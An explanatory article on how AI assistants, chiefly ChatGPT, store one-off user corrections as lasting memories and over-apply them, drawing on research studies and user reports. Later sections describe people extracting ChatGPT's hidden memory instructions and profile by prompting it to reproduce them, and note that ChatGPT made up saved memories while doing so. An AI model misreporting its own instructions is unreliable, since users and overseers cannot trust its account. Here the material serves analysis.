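# How One-Off User Corrections Become Permanent Memories in AI Assistants

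## What it means for a correction to become a permanent memory

Many AI assistants, including ChatGPT and several coding tools, store short notes about a user and consult them in later conversations. Some of these notes begin as corrections, in which the user tells the assistant that it should have done something differently. A correction may express a lasting preference about all later tasks of some kind, but often it concerns only the current task. If the assistant stores such a one-off correction and follows it from then on, the correction has become a permanent memory.

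Suppose an assistant drafts a paragraph for a user's slide, and the user replies, "Too long, cut it to three bullets." The assistant cuts the text and also stores the note "User prefers answers in three bullets." Weeks later, the same user asks for a detailed comparison of two mortgages and gets three bullets. The answer may leave out the early repayment charges or what happens when the fixed rate ends. By then the user has forgotten the slide, and nothing in the answer mentions it.

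The problem is the correction's scope, the set of later situations to which the user means it to apply. Here the user meant it for one slide, but the three-bullet note covers every answer the assistant will ever give. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that keep information across sessions, proposes a rule against this called "scope non-expansion", under which a system that stores or rewrites a piece of information may keep or narrow its scope but may not silently widen it. The survey also explains that widening a preference does more damage than widening a fact, because the model can weigh a stored fact as evidence, whereas a stored preference, such as the three-bullet note, works as a standing instruction.

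### How stored text reaches a model

A language model, the program that writes the assistant's answers, keeps nothing between conversations by itself. It works from the text in its context window, the input it receives for a single call, and that input is gone when the call ends. On its own, the model would answer the mortgage question without any information about the slide.

Memory is an addition outside the model. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, a test of how memory narrows the variety of answers, describe it in three expressions:

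M = W(H)

r = R(M, q)

y ~ π(· | q, r)

H is the history of the user's messages and the assistant's replies. W stands for everything the system does to write and manage memory, and it turns H into a store, M. When a new request q arrives, the retrieval step R picks the stored items r that seem relevant. The model π then produces the answer y from q and r.

In the example, H contains the whole conversation about the slide and M contains the note. The mortgage question is q, and r includes the note because a rule about "answers" seems relevant to almost any request. H does not appear in the last expression, so the model that answers the mortgage question receives the note "User prefers answers in three bullets" but not the exchange that produced it. Some systems retrieve the original conversation, and Tan and colleagues include a simple one in their comparison. The four more elaborate systems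 they test all build their own memory store from the history.

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026), an experiment on how stored preferences affect advice, puts the memories in a bulleted list in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes the user's message. Designs differ in how much they insert. *Jarvis* (2026), which describes a voice assistant, loads the user's profile of facts and preferences into every decision and fetches older facts and records of past tasks only on demand. A rule stored in such a profile reaches the model even when the request has nothing to do with it.

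A memory write stores text for later conversations. Sometimes the user asks for one, but in the slide example nobody did, so the note is an automatic memory. It is permanent only in the sense that it has no end date. It stays until the user deletes it or the system removes it during consolidation, a later pass that merges, rewrites or deletes stored memories.

### Where the example can go wrong

Four steps lead from the slide to the mortgage answer, and each can fail. First, the assistant decides that a remark about one slide is worth storing. Second, it rewords "cut it to three bullets" as a statement about what the user prefers, without mentioning the slide. Third, it applies the note to a later request that explicitly asked for detail. Fourth, the note is not removed after the slide is finished. Even deleting the old conversation may not help, since OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for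 ChatGPT* (2024) explains that deleting a chat does not delete ChatGPT's memories.

A better outcome at any one of these steps could have saved the comparison. If the note had read "wanted three bullets on a presentation slide", the model would have had a reason to set it aside. This is why researchers test the steps separately. To test wording alone, *MemFail* (2026), a set of stress tests for memory systems, takes a preference that the system has certainly stored and counts an error if "sushi" has become "Asian food" or "jazz" has become "music".

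Cahyono tested storing and rewording together. A user discussed a practical matter, such as organising a garage, and mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. The model then wrote notes on the session. Four of the five models recorded the remark in 99% or 100% of episodes, and the fifth did so in 78%. One model's note called for gentle, reassuring language and didn't mention the garage. The result is better evidence about rewording than about the decision to store, because the test required notes after every session, while real products save selectively. A person who admits to being hopeless with numbers may also mean it generally, so the slide remark is a clearer example of a wish with a narrow scope.

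The closest evidence on later use comes from another part of the same experiment. Cahyono asked the five models 100 everyday questions about matters such as money, health and safety, with and without the line "Prefers short, simple answers" added to memory. Without the line, 4% to 16% of answers, depending on the model, left out at least one item the user needed for the decision. With it, 12% to 64% did. Twenty of the questions, such as whether to choose term or whole life insurance, resembled the mortgage request because the right choice depended on the user's own priorities. On these, the models picked an option without laying out the trade-off in 3% to 38% of answers with the line, and almost never without it.

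In this experiment, one stored line about brevity changed all five models' answers to questions the user did not have in mind. However, the models were inexpensive, and AI systems wrote and checked the questions, with Cahyono as the only human reviewer. The experiment also did not show that the omissions lead people to worse decisions.

An assistant can store a genuine preference in exactly the right words and still over-apply it, which means following it outside its intended scope. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) gave eight models preferences that were true and still current. They paired each preference with one request in two situations, only one of which the preference suited. In one pair, the user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market stall. In the situation the preference doesn't suit, the user's wristband holds only enough credit for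 the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and getting coffee later at another shop. Across the eight models, the written answers followed the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the scored pairs. Lu and colleagues used an AI judge for the scoring and left out pairs in which an answer hedged by offering both options.

### Two opposite errors

Suppose the user's company allows only three bullets on any slide, and the user expected the assistant to follow this rule from then on. The user would word the correction the same way, but an assistant that discarded it would now be at fault, because the next slide would come back as a paragraph and the user would have to repeat the correction.

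An assistant can make two errors with corrections. It can keep a one-off correction, treating a wish about one task as a rule for others, or it can lose a lasting preference, failing to apply it to later tasks where the user wanted it to hold. Much of the research starts from the second error. *TellOnce* (2026) studies how an explicit correction to a coding agent becomes a durable rule, with the appropriate scope, that the agent can reuse in future tasks. *MindMemOS* (2026), which presents a memory system from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, covers both errors, noting that the system may discard useful corrections or turn passing feedback into unconditional long-term memory.

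An assistant can store a correction that was meant only once, or fail to store a lasting preference. Reducing one error tends to increase the other because the assistant has to decide on little evidence. "Cut it to three bullets" could be a one-time request or a lasting preference. An assistant that requires stronger evidence before it stores anything will keep fewer one-off corrections, but it will also miss lasting preferences that users express in passing.

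*Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) measures this trade-off for memories in general, not specifically for corrections. The system stores a candidate memory only if its score clears a threshold. At a threshold of 0.40, it stored everything. The published rates imply that 36 of every 100 candidates were worth storing. Raising the threshold to 0.55 kept out 15 of the 64 unwanted candidates and lost 2 of the 36 wanted ones, which seems worthwhile. Raising it further to 0.60 kept out only 3 more unwanted candidates and lost 4 more wanted ones. From 0.65 upwards, the system missed over 40% of the memories worth storing.

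Existing designs can be placed on this scale. *Jarvis* contrasts "I usually spend forty dollars", which belongs in the profile, with "Only sixty tonight", which belongs to the evening's task. Nothing enters the profile unless a model judges, with a threshold of 0.8, that the speaker is explicitly stating a lasting fact or asking the assistant to remember one. This works well when people say "usually" or "tonight". The slide remark contains no such word, so the assistant would probably discard it, which would be right in the original example but wrong in the company with the three-bullet rule. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), on another voice assistant, describes an optional learning step that changes the user's profile only after several sessions have supplied corroborating evidence. Through this step, a single remark about one slide would not change the profile, and neither would a lasting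 wish that the user reveals only once, although the design has a separate place for explicit preferences.

The same tension arises when the model uses what the assistant has stored. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for excessive personalisation, found that agents with memory scored 26.2% to 61.1% lower than the same agents without it, and that attempts to curb the excess also reduced wanted personalisation. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) reports the opposite failure, in which models did worse when they had to extend a stated preference to a new situation with the same underlying reason than when the request matched the original preference. Switching memory off would end over-application, but it would also remove every lasting preference.

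A system that learns more about what the user meant can reduce both errors at once, while one that only becomes stricter or more lenient trades one error for the other. Users can notice a lost preference as soon as the assistant repeats the old mistake, but they may never notice that it has kept a one-off correction. Cahyono found that with the brevity line stored in memory, 78% to 96% of the answers that lacked a critical item contained no sign that anything was missing.

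### Three similar failures with different causes

If the slide dealt with quarterly revenue and the assistant stored "User works in finance", it would have made up a fact, and comparing the note with the conversation would expose the error. The three-bullet note is harder to catch because the user did ask for three bullets. To collect reliable preferences from real conversations for their benchmark, Tan and colleagues first excluded conversations that consisted mostly of rewriting, translating or summarising text, because these typically express temporary requirements. The slide request is of this kind, and "shorten" is one of the filter's keywords. They then had a model check each candidate preference, and discarded any that disagreed with the dialogue or overstated the scope of what the user had said.

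Other memories were once true but have gone out of date. A user who wanted three bullets for everything last year may now want full explanations. The consolidation pass in *MindMemOS* looks for such conflicts and archives the older record when a newer one supersedes it. The slide note has no later statement to conflict with it, because the user never held the stored preference and so never changed it. The note was wrong from the start. *MindMemOS* therefore handles one-off corrections differently. They create no new lasting memory, but they can prompt the system to correct or delete an existing entry that wrongly preserved a one-off correction.

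Finally, a user may write a general rule on purpose. ChatGPT has a separate feature for this, Custom Instructions, which OpenAI recommends for explicit directions. If someone enters "Answer everything in three bullets" there and then gets a three-bullet mortgage comparison, the assistant has applied the rule as broadly as the user wrote it, even if the user later regrets the rule and edits it. The automatic memory could contain the same sentence, word for word. The two differ in provenance, the record of where a stored item came from and how the system transformed it, and a memory that contains only the sentence has lost that record.

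## What one correction shows about a lasting preference

When a user says "Too long, cut it to three bullets" about a slide, they are pointing out a fault in one draft and asking for a specific fix. They don't say whether the next slide or email should look the same, so an assistant wouldn't find the answer even if it kept the whole exchange.

### Why users leave the scope out

In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about what they do when a conversational assistant gets something wrong. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities, and five had little experience with complex tasks. Participants mostly commented on the latest answer and said just enough to move the task forward, as in "Improve the flow". They almost never commented on how the assistant should work in general. Four found it hard to explain why an answer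 was wrong, so corrections often lack the reason that would show how broadly they apply.

Sharma and colleagues use the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation to analyse the interviews. Under one maxim, speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more. The researchers conclude that users consistently give too little. However, the slide remark gave the assistant everything it needed to fix the slide. Adding "but I have no view about emails" would sound odd, because nobody was discussing emails. The remark gives too little information only for deciding what to store, and the user may not know that the assistant is doing this. The interviews did not focus on memory, so they support this explanation only indirectly.

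### What the slide remark leaves open

The remark leaves at least five dimensions of scope open:

| Dimension | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Until this slide is finished | Indefinitely |
| Kind of task | Slides | Anything the assistant writes |
| Project | This presentation | All of the user's projects |
| Audience | The managers who will see the presentation | Any reader, including the user |
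| Triggering condition | Only when the text must fit a small space | Always |

The other four dimensions matter only if the wish lasts beyond this slide. If it does, even two possible readings of each dimension allow sixteen different rules. The user may want three bullets on every slide for these managers, or wherever space is short, or throughout this presentation whoever reads it. The stored note "User prefers answers in three bullets" reflects the broader reading of every dimension. All of these rules could produce the same next slide, so a user who is happy with that slide has not confirmed the note. The rules would produce different answers only later, when the user asks about mortgages.

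The remark also may not reveal anything about this particular user. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) includes a prompt for an AI evaluator to judge whether one user's feedback would improve the answer for other users with the same question. The prompt lists "Make it shorter" as an example of purely subjective feedback, which would not improve the answer for others. That is a reasonable default, but almost anyone might find a full paragraph on a slide too long, and a complaint that most people would have made is weak evidence of a personal preference.

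It is especially hard to specify when a correction applies because two requests can look alike but differ in the one respect that matters. *COUNTERMEM* (2026), which presents a memory system for AI agents, tests this with tasks that resemble earlier ones but make the stored correction wrong. With ReasoningBank, the comparison system, the agent retrieved guidance in 88.2% of these tasks and solved 36.4%. With COUNTERMEM, which relies on explicit conditions, it retrieved guidance in 91.5% and solved 49.8%. Similarity is therefore a poor test of whether a correction applies. Explicit conditions helped, but the agent still failed about half the tasks. Some of those failures probably reflect ordinary difficulty, since it solved only 67.4% in the original environment.

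### Cues to what the user meant

Phrases about duration are the clearest sign of whether a correction should last. "This time" marks a one-off correction, so *TellOnce* applies "be detailed this time" to the current task and leaves the stored preference unchanged. "From now on" suggests a lasting preference, but a user who types it halfway through a presentation may mean only the remaining slides. When a correction contains neither phrase, the assistant can infer little from their absence, because users tend to leave out the scope whether or not they want the change to last.

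A stated reason can settle several questions about a correction's scope at once. If a user says, "Cut it to three bullets, the template has no room for more," the request is tied to the template. If the user says, "Cut it to three bullets, I read everything on my phone," the request also applies to emails and perhaps even to mortgage comparisons, at least until the user is working at a desk again. In both cases, the assistant can check whether the reason applies to a later request, but users often struggle to give a reason.

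Repeated corrections become stronger evidence of a lasting preference with each new kind of task they cover. Three complaints about one presentation may have a single cause, such as a cramped template. The same complaint about a slide, an email and a recipe is more likely to reflect a general preference, because the three have little in common except the user.

An explicit "remember this" is the strongest sign that the user wants something kept, because it is an instruction about memory itself. It settles how long the preference should last, but does not settle the other dimensions. A user whose company allows only three bullets on any slide could say "Remember this: three bullets" and mean only slides. An assistant that stored "User prefers answers in three bullets" would have been right to store something, but would still spoil the mortgage comparison. Waiting for an explicit request therefore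 prevents many unwanted memories, but it does not stop an assistant from applying a memory too broadly.

This ranking is based on what the phrases ordinarily mean, not on measurement. Some systems sort corrections by such cues before storing anything.

### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a single complaint should count. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that 20% of users have a lasting wish for short answers. When such a user receives a long answer, the probability of a complaint about its length is 0.6. For a user without the wish it is 0.15, because some answers are simply too long for their purpose. After one complaint, the probability that the user has the lasting wish is:

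(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.12 / 0.24 = 0.5

Users with the wish are four times as likely to complain, but there are four times as many users without it, so the two groups produce equal numbers of complaints. If the same user then complains about length in a different task, the probability rises again:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.3 / 0.375 = 0.8

Suppose instead that the user accepts a long answer after the first complaint. The probability of accepting it is 0.4 with the wish and 0.85 without it:

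(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 0.2 / 0.625 = 0.32

An assistant that stores the rule after the first complaint may never get evidence that the user accepts long answers, because it stops writing them. Whether a probability of 0.5 or 0.8 that the preference is lasting justifies storing the rule depends on how harmful it is to store a temporary preference compared with failing to store a lasting one.

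The second update assumes that, whether or not the user has the lasting wish, the first complaint doesn't make the second any more or less likely. This assumption fails when something other than the wish causes both complaints. If the whole presentation uses a cramped template, a user without the wish who complained about one slide might complain about the next with probability 0.6 instead of 0.15. A user with the wish would be equally likely to complain again, so the probability that the user has it would stay at 0.5. Users also repeat themselves because the assistant failed to comply the first time, as many of those interviewed by Sharma and colleagues did. An assistant that counts each repeat as new evidence will become too confident that the user has a lasting wish.

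Silence can also be misleading. One participant described accepting a poor reply and fixing it by hand because that was quicker, and five others reported similar habits. If users with the wish had tired of complaining and now accepted a long answer with probability 0.7, one acceptance would lower the estimate only from 0.5 to 0.45. An assistant can't count on getting a second complaint either. Sharma and colleagues cite a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4% contained any feedback.

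So far the calculation has considered only a wish that covers all answers. Suppose that 20% of users have this wish, another 20% have a lasting wish for short slides only, and 60% have neither. A complaint has probability 0.6 where a wish applies and 0.15 elsewhere. The probabilities, rounded to two places, are then:

| Evidence | Short answers everywhere | Short slides only | No lasting wish |
|---|---|---|---|
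| None yet | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| One complaint, about a slide | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| A second complaint, about a slide in an unrelated presentation | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| A second complaint, about an email instead | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Two complaints about slides make it almost certain that the user has a lasting preference, but they give the assistant no evidence about whether it extends beyond slides. Only the email distinguishes a preference about slides from a broader one.

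### Over-application when the user states the scope

A user who names the kind of task or the audience removes much of this uncertainty, but the model still has to respect the limit. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) gave an early formal statement of that problem. It starts from one sentence of feedback and separates in-scope requests, where the feedback should change the answer, from out-of-scope requests, where it should not. It also includes near-scope requests, which are out of scope but resemble in-scope ones. For example, one piece of feedback asks for code without explanation in reply to specific Python coding questions. A request for a queue class in Python is in scope, a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing is near-scope, and a question about the Haitian revolution is unrelated.

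The researchers wrote 50 pieces of feedback themselves and had GPT-4 write another 50. They told GPT-4 to combine a desired effect with a domain, using a word such as "when" or "for". One example they gave it was "Be more concise when emailing my boss Jared". This feedback is much easier to interpret than the slide remark because the user says where it applies.

Stephan and colleagues scored each method by comparing its answers with those of the unmodified model. In-scope adherence runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much better the new answers follow the feedback. Out-of-scope change measures how far adherence shifts, in either direction, on requests the feedback shouldn't affect. GPT-4 judged adherence for most of the feedback, and simple rules did so for 14 pieces. The last row of the table shows their own method, C3PO.

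| Method | In-scope adherence (higher is better) | Out-of-scope change (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback placed in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Same, after reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Training on answers revised to follow the feedback | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| Same, plus original answers to out-of-scope requests | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| Training to prefer revised over original answers, in-scope only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
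| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

The first method most resembles a stored memory because it includes the feedback as text in every request. The prompt included an instruction to apply the feedback only where it was relevant, but the model still changed its out-of-scope answers considerably. Random differences between two answers also add to this score, because it ignores the direction of a change, but they are unlikely to explain most of the 0.503, since two other methods scored 0.150 or less. Making the model reason about relevance first halved the unwanted change but also removed much of the wanted adherence. A stricter storage threshold creates the same trade-off.

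C3PO, short for Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization, turns the sentence of feedback into training examples. GPT-4 first lists categories of request where the feedback might apply, then writes in-scope and near-scope requests for each. Unrelated requests come from an existing dataset. The model answers all of them as it normally would, and revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. Training then minimises a sum of three terms:

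L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ L_SFT(near-scope)

The first term, direct preference optimisation, trains the model to favour the revised answer over the original. The other two use supervised fine-tuning to train it to reproduce its original answers, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly. Raising λ₂ above 0.1 sharply reduced in-scope adherence and did little more to prevent over-application. With the chosen weights, C3PO kept most of the adherence the prompt achieved and cut the out-of-scope change by 70%.

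The experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small model by today's standards, so the exact scores may not carry over. However, Lu and colleagues' *PairPref* found the problem in newer models too.

C3PO trains the model's weights, the numerical values that determine its behaviour, and writes no memories. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), classifies feedback by when it takes effect. The same sentence of feedback can improve one answer, persist across tasks through memory, or alter all later behaviour through training. C3PO belongs to the last group, so the user has no memory entry to read or delete. It also relies on GPT-4 to work out where the feedback applies. Given only "too long, cut it to three bullets", GPT-4 would have to guess where it applies, and C3PO would train that guess into the model.

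*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method, SLIFT, that starts from messages users wrote in real conversations, often without any stated scope. It splits each message into single points and compares each point with the original task. A point is a Fix if every answer that fully satisfies the task must also satisfy that point. If only some of those answers satisfy it, the point is a Spec, an optional refinement. A point that gives no reliable direction for improving the answer is Null. For example, correcting a factual error is a Fix, asking for an analogy from the kitchen is a Spec, and an unrelated request for a poem is Null. The slide remark would probably be a Spec, since longer text could also have met the original request.

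SLIFT trains Fixes into the model's default behaviour, and a second component uses Specs to learn when a refinement suits the task. In a sample of feedback from real users, 18% to 19% of the points were Fixes, 43% to 44% were Specs and about 38% were Null, depending on which of two models labelled them. An independent AI judge agreed with 83% to 85% of the labels it checked. Fewer than one point in five therefore justified a change for everyone. These figures do not measure how many corrections are one-off, because a Spec can still be one person's lasting preference.

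Li and colleagues also found that the original task helps in judging scope. When they hid it from the labelling step, the score of one of the two models on MemoryBench, a test of learning from feedback, fell from 53.2 to 50.7. The score fell to 51.1 when they instead trained Specs into the default behaviour. The loss was much larger when they left out the training examples in which the right decision was to change nothing. The same model's score on a strict test of instruction-following then dropped from 69.7 to 57.6, probably because it had started adding refinements to answers that already met the user's instructions.

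## How ChatGPT turns remarks into saved memories

ChatGPT has had four ways of carrying a remark into later conversations. Since 2024, users have been able to tell it to remember something, and it has also saved entries without being asked. In 2025 OpenAI added a profile that a background process compiles from past chats, and in June 2026 it added a summary that a newer version of that process keeps rewriting. The four differ in who decides that a remark is worth keeping, but in all of them software chooses the words, and OpenAI describes no step where the user approves the text before ChatGPT stores it.

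| Path | Who decides to keep the remark | Who words it | What the user sees | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Remember this" (2024) | The user | The model | A notice after the save, and the entry in settings | Works, at least with the older list of entries |
| Automatic save (2024) | The model | The model | The same notice and entry | Works on some accounts |
| Profile from past chats (2025) | A background process | The same process | In 2025, nothing | Some accounts still have the setting |
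| Memory summary (2026) | A background process | The same process | A summary that may omit details | The current system |

The last column is based on the help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, where OpenAI calls the list of saved memories "legacy" and the new system "improved memory". Users who have the option can switch between them. ChatGPT saves entries without being asked "when that behavior is available", but OpenAI does not specify which accounts have it. It is also unclear whether telling ChatGPT to "remember this" creates a separate entry under improved memory or only contributes to the summary.

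### The "bio" tool

ChatGPT uses the same tool, named "bio", whether the user asks it to remember something or it saves a memory automatically. The model writes a plain-text message to the tool, and the system stores each message as one saved memory. The text then appears in later conversations in a part of the system prompt headed "Model Set Context".

The day after OpenAI announced memory in February 2024, the software developer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print the description it had been given of its memory tool. The central instruction was to "write whatever information you want to remember". The description contained no criteria for what to keep and no guidance on wording, so the model's choices must have depended on what it had learned in training.

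Dejan's *GPT-5 System Prompt*, an unofficial copy of the text the model received, suggests that the instructions were much longer by August 2025. Zei33's *ChatGPT 4o System Prompt* (2026) contains a shorter version, dated September 2025, with the same two grounds for saving and the same sample entries. Models can misreport their instructions, but the parts that match in both copies are more credible.

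The model should save information when the user asks it to, or when the information will be useful in future conversations and "valid for a long time". In the longer copy, the model must save whatever the user asks it to, even something trivial or fleeting, and must ask if it is unsure whether the user wants something saved. A phrase such as "from now on" is one sign that information will stay useful and valid. The model should leave out short-lived facts, details with no clear future relevance, and information from text that the user wants translated or rewritten.

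Suppose the user adds "Remember this" to the slide remark. Under the unofficial instructions, the model has to save it, and the entry should normally begin with "User". The rest of the wording is a matter of inference. The required clarification concerns only whether to save, so the model could write "User prefers answers in three bullets" without asking whether the preference also applies to emails. Both copies tell the model to stay close to the user's words when it deletes a memory, but not when it creates one. However, one sample entry keeps a condition, recording that the user likes concise confirmations "when they ask to double check a prior response". A model that imitated this entry might limit the three bullets to slides.

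Without "Remember this", the model ought to discard the remark, because the length of one slide will not matter for long. That too is an inference, and the model could also save the remark without violating its instructions. The exclusion for short-lived facts may not apply, because the remark is a request rather than a fact. The exclusion for rewriting covers information in the slide's text, not what the user wants done with it.

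Another rule in the longer copy could cause a save by accident. The model should call the bio tool before it replies with a phrase such as "got it". This is presumably meant to stop the model from promising to remember something it hasn't stored, but "got it" is also a normal way to accept a correction. A model that applied the rule literally would have to save the slide remark before answering, "Got it, here are three bullets."

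In September 2024, after feedback on an early test, OpenAI introduced a "Memory updated" notice that leads to the stored entries. According to the longer copy, the user also sees the full text of everything saved to memory. A user who reads this text can catch the three-bullet note immediately, but one busy with the next slide may not look.

### What ChatGPT saved from real conversations

OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), which announced the newest memory system, describes the older saved memories as relying on "strong cues", such as an instruction to remember a trip. Data from real users suggest that ChatGPT often saved memories based on weaker cues.

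*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed ChatGPT histories that 80 people had requested under European data protection law and then donated. The participants came from the research platform Prolific, mostly lived in Europe or the United States, and each had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers searched the histories for the message confirming that ChatGPT had saved a memory, and traced each one back to what the user had just typed. They found 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 participants.

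Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message with a detectable request such as "remember" or "add to memory". By this count, ChatGPT created the other 96% unasked, but the true share may be lower. The search terms Dash and colleagues list are all English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. The list also lacks phrases such as "from now on", so the search might have missed a request like "From now on, use metric units". Even if it missed four requests for every one it found, ChatGPT would still have created about 80% of the entries unasked.

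Some of the messages behind these entries contained little evidence of a lasting preference. One user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". Another user, in what reads like a one-off correction, asked ChatGPT to give someone, apparently a character in a draft, a more interesting occupation than travel writer and photographer. ChatGPT stored the new occupation, creative director for a sustainable fashion brand, as a fact. It did not store a rule such as "User dislikes travel writers", which would have been the equivalent of the three-bullet note.

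No published study appears to have measured how often ChatGPT saves one-off corrections. Dash and colleagues report related figures, but these don't fill the gap. They found that about 38% of the entries contained a desire, a category that includes both preferences about answers and life goals. They treat desires as durable and conclude that ChatGPT favours lasting information, as OpenAI's policy intends. However, a request for three bullets would count as a desire even if the user wanted them for only one slide.

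To check the entries' accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare them with each user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. This check does not test scope either. The three-bullet note might score well because the user did ask for three bullets.

To measure the error, researchers would have to identify the corrections in such histories, ask the users which ones they meant to last, and compare the answers with what ChatGPT stored. They would also need conversations in which ChatGPT stored nothing. Dash and colleagues' sample excludes these, since all of its 22,971 user messages come from conversations with at least one memory write. Even in those conversations, ChatGPT wrote a memory after only about 9% of messages.

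### The profile drawn from past chats

In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past chats as well as saved memories. A background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, reads many conversations and compiles notes. The user does not have to ask for this, and no single message needs to contain a strong cue.

In 2025, ChatGPT had no page where users could read these notes. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) obtained them by asking ChatGPT to reproduce the text under certain headings. The section headed "Assistant Response Preferences" is the part of the profile closest to a list of stored rules. The entries he quotes from it describe his behaviour in the third person, with words such as "sometimes" and "frequently", and generalise over many chats. According to one, he asks for entertaining personas, such as a dramatic pelican or a Russian-accented walrus,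 but "always expects practical and actionable content underneath the playful tone". According to another, he often cross-checks information, particularly on research-heavy topics, and tends to ask for recalculations or other sources.

This wording keeps more of the circumstances than "User prefers answers in three bullets", so the model can infer that the walrus belonged to playful requests. Willison had worried that an occasional silly conversation would have too much influence, but after reading the profile he conceded that ChatGPT had summarised his chats with good taste. He still objected to the loss of control. He had been able to browse and delete the older notes, but ChatGPT added the profile to his conversations without his permission. When he asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume, ChatGPT included a sign for Half Moon Bay, the Californian town where he lives.

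Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a 2025 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, reports the same headings. In the text he obtained, the section on response preferences began with an instruction to use these "assumed user preferences" to improve the model's answers. An entry that only describes the user can therefore act as a stored rule. One of the 15 entries on his main account recorded that he prefers structured formatting, because he had asked for XML, JSON or code blocks in several interactions. ChatGPT had apparently turned requests about particular outputs into a general preference. Every entry he saw was labeled "Confidence=high", so the label could not help the model separate well-supported preferences from guesses.

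Both men relied on ChatGPT to reproduce text that OpenAI had not published. Rehberger checked his findings on two accounts, but he also found that ChatGPT made up some saved memories while printing the prompt. The headings are therefore more reliable than the exact wording of any entry.

OpenAI documents only that ChatGPT could draw on the conversation containing the slide remark and that a background process chose what to keep. Rehberger's findings suggest what happened in between. One section held about 40 recent chats, each with a short title and every message the user had typed, but none of ChatGPT's replies. While the presentation chat was among them, a new conversation would have included "Too long, cut it to three bullets" word for word, and perhaps a title mentioning the slide, but not the paragraph that was too long.

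Once the chat had dropped off that list, the remark could remain only in the profile. The profile entries that Willison and Rehberger found mostly summarise repeated behaviour, so one remark about one slide would probably not affect them. Ten such remarks might produce the entry "User prefers concise, bulleted content", even if they were all about a single cramped template.

### The continually updated summary

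In June 2026, OpenAI launched a system that uses a newer version of dreaming. OpenAI says the system "continually updates a broader summary of relevant context", whereas the legacy list consists of separate items. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* reports that OpenAI argued saved memories often became stale, could contradict one another and relied on users to manage updates.

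The background process decides what to keep and how to word it. Users can now read and correct a summary of the result. However, the summary may omit details that ChatGPT can still use, so ChatGPT may have kept the preference for three bullets even if the summary doesn't mention it.

OpenAI does not explain how the process would treat the slide remark, "Cut it to three bullets". It lists instructions about how ChatGPT should respond as one kind of preference that memory should follow, and gives the example "don't bring up Stan again". The wording of that correction suggests that it should last. The slide remark is also an instruction about a response, and the announcement contains no criterion for telling the two apart. The process might drop the slide remark, keep it as a detail of the presentation, or merge it with other remarks into a general preference for brevity.

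OpenAI says ChatGPT can update memories as time passes. After a trip to Singapore in July, for example, it can revise "You're going to Singapore" to record that the trip has taken place. In the same way, ChatGPT could stop applying the slide remark if the summary linked it to a presentation with a date. If the summary recorded only a preference for three bullets, ChatGPT would have no date showing that the preference had expired.

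OpenAI evaluates memory by how well ChatGPT recalls facts, applies preferences and keeps up with the passage of time, and it reports that the new system is better at all three. It describes no test of whether ChatGPT ignores a preference where it does not apply, so the new system could also apply preferences more often where they are not relevant.

### What users report

In *Why I Turned Off ChatGPT's Memory*, Taylor (2026) describes asking for help with barbecue ribs and getting "Hoboken Dinner Upgrade Ideas" because he had recently moved to Hoboken. He also wonders whether ChatGPT might draft a user's emails in a formal tone because the user once asked it to sound professional for a job application. This would closely match the slide example, but Taylor raises it only as a possibility. In his most striking case, ChatGPT tried to make even a basic website feature "dope" because of a Kanye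 West quotation he had put in his custom instructions himself.

Other users have complained that ChatGPT lost instructions they meant to keep. On OpenAI's community forum, Deltarune, in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, objected that an automatic summary cannot reliably preserve the precise details, exceptions and priorities in what a user has deliberately saved. Another person in the thread had used saved memories as a configuration file, with entries on when to ask questions and how to patch drafts instead of rewriting them. After the switch to summaries, this user found ChatGPT's answers more flattering and overly agreeable. A third user, who used to call up stored writing frameworks with a short prompt, found that ChatGPT now recalled some of the rules only partly and missed others.

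These reports come from individuals who relied on memory unusually heavily, and the thread has no answers from before and after the change to compare. Someone signing as "Mark G." replied that the summary was not intended to replace saved memories. But OpenAI now labels the saved memories list "legacy", and according to the help page, users can return to it only "where the option is available".

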